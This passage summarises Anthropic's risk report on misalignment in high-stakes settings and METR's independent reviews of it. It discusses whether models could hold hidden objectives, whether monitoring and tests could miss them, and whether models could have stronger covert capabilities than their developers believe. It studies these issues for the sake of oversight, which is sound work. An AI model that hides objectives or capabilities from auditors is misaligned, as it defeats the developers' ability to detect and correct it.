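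Anthropic supports the first claim with four kinds of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to cause misalignment, an examination of how the current models were trained, and direct tests of those models. It considers two of these enough to make hidden misalignment unlikely and the other two enough to make it only somewhat unlikely. Together they justify a stronger conclusion only if they don't share a weakness. For example, if the tests can't detect a certain kind of misalignment in current models, similar tests may have missed it in earlier ones, and good experience with those models would add little evidence.

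METR, which independently evaluates AI models, reviewed the section of Anthropic's risk report on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing. METR changed only minor points in response to Anthropic's feedback, and none of its conclusions.

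Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

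METR used similar reasoning a year earlier in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which concerned Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR agreed that the risk was low, partly because the models' capabilities were limited, and noted that the evaluations could have missed some misaligned reasoning.

In both years, the evidence that the models could do only limited harm was stronger than the evidence that they had no hidden objective. Auditors have to measure this limit again as models improve, and the measurement is only as good as their ability to elicit hidden skills. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Training a model on a correct demonstration is a promising check, but the auditor has to know which skill to test and be able to show the model how to do it.
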